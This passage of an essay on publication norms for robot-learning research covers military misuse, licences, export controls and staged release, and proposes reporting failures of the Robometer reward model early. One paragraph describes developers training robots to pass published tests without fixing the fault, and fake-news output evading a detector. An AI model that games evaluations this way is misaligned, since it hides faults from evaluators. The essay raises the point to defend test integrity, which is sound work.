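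Armed forces are already interested in learned control. The fast-jet study involved a defence company, and in 2023 the US defence research agency DARPA used machine-learning software to fly a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against a piloted one. A military with its own experts may gain little from a published method. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging misuse only by such capable actors, because groups with less skill and computing power gain more from ready-made code and weights.

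Licences and export rules offer limited protection. Apache 2.0 does not restrict what people use a model for, so a weapons manufacturer can use Robometer on the same terms as a hospital. A stricter licence could forbid military use, but it would mainly deter organisations that expect to be sued. US export controls generally do not cover openly published technology and software. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued controls on the weights of the most computationally demanding AI models, but it exempted openly published weights, and in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. Once researchers publish a robot model, they can therefore do little to control who receives it.

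Partnership on AI considers wide publication the responsible choice for most research. For the rare papers that pose a serious risk, it suggests removing sensitive details, releasing the work in stages or giving code only to vetted people. It recommends that conferences ask a separate panel with varied expertise to make these decisions. The panel should not rely only on the risks that authors list, because that would give authors a reason to leave out the worst ones. A detailed list can also give attackers ideas, so editors may need to shorten the published version.

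### Publishing failures now and efficiency gains later

One compromise would be to publish failures and evaluations immediately but delay methods that mainly make training cheaper. This would give safety researchers the information they need without immediately lowering companies' costs.

An obvious objection is that developers learn from a failure report what to fix. Amin and colleagues needed only two rounds of practice to fix their robot's trouble with one shirt position, and in Critch's model every such fix makes the launch happen sooner.

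In the drawer experiment, training on the repaired Robometer instead of the original reduced wrong-drawer failures by 9 points in simulation and 13 on the real arm. It raised success by about 4 points in simulation and 1 on the real arm, gains small enough to be chance. The report and its repair therefore did much more to make the robot follow instructions than to make it skilful. They may still help a company sell robots, since customers dislike a machine that opens the wrong drawer, but customers would have noticed that fault and complained without the report.

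The objection is weaker for faults that customers cannot see, because companies have little reason to look for them. Publishing research on such a fault lets buyers and regulators test for it, which could delay a launch as easily as speed it up.

Developers might also train a robot to pass a published test without fixing the underlying fault. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with Grover, a model that writes fake news articles. When its developers filtered out the articles that a detector recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Evaluators could publish their method, their results and some examples, but keep other test cases private and replace them regularly.

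A harder problem is that outsiders cannot report failures in a method they cannot use. If Liang and colleagues had delayed Robometer for a year, the drawer study would have had to wait too. The compromise therefore works only if independent testers get access during the delay, through a hosted service or an agreement not to share the weights.

With so many groups competing in this field, a delay of a few months would do little to slow deployment, but it could allow time for such testing. Researchers had been training robots on Robometer's scores for months before Luo and colleagues published their repair. If testers had been given early access, Liang and colleagues might have been able to release the model and the repair together.
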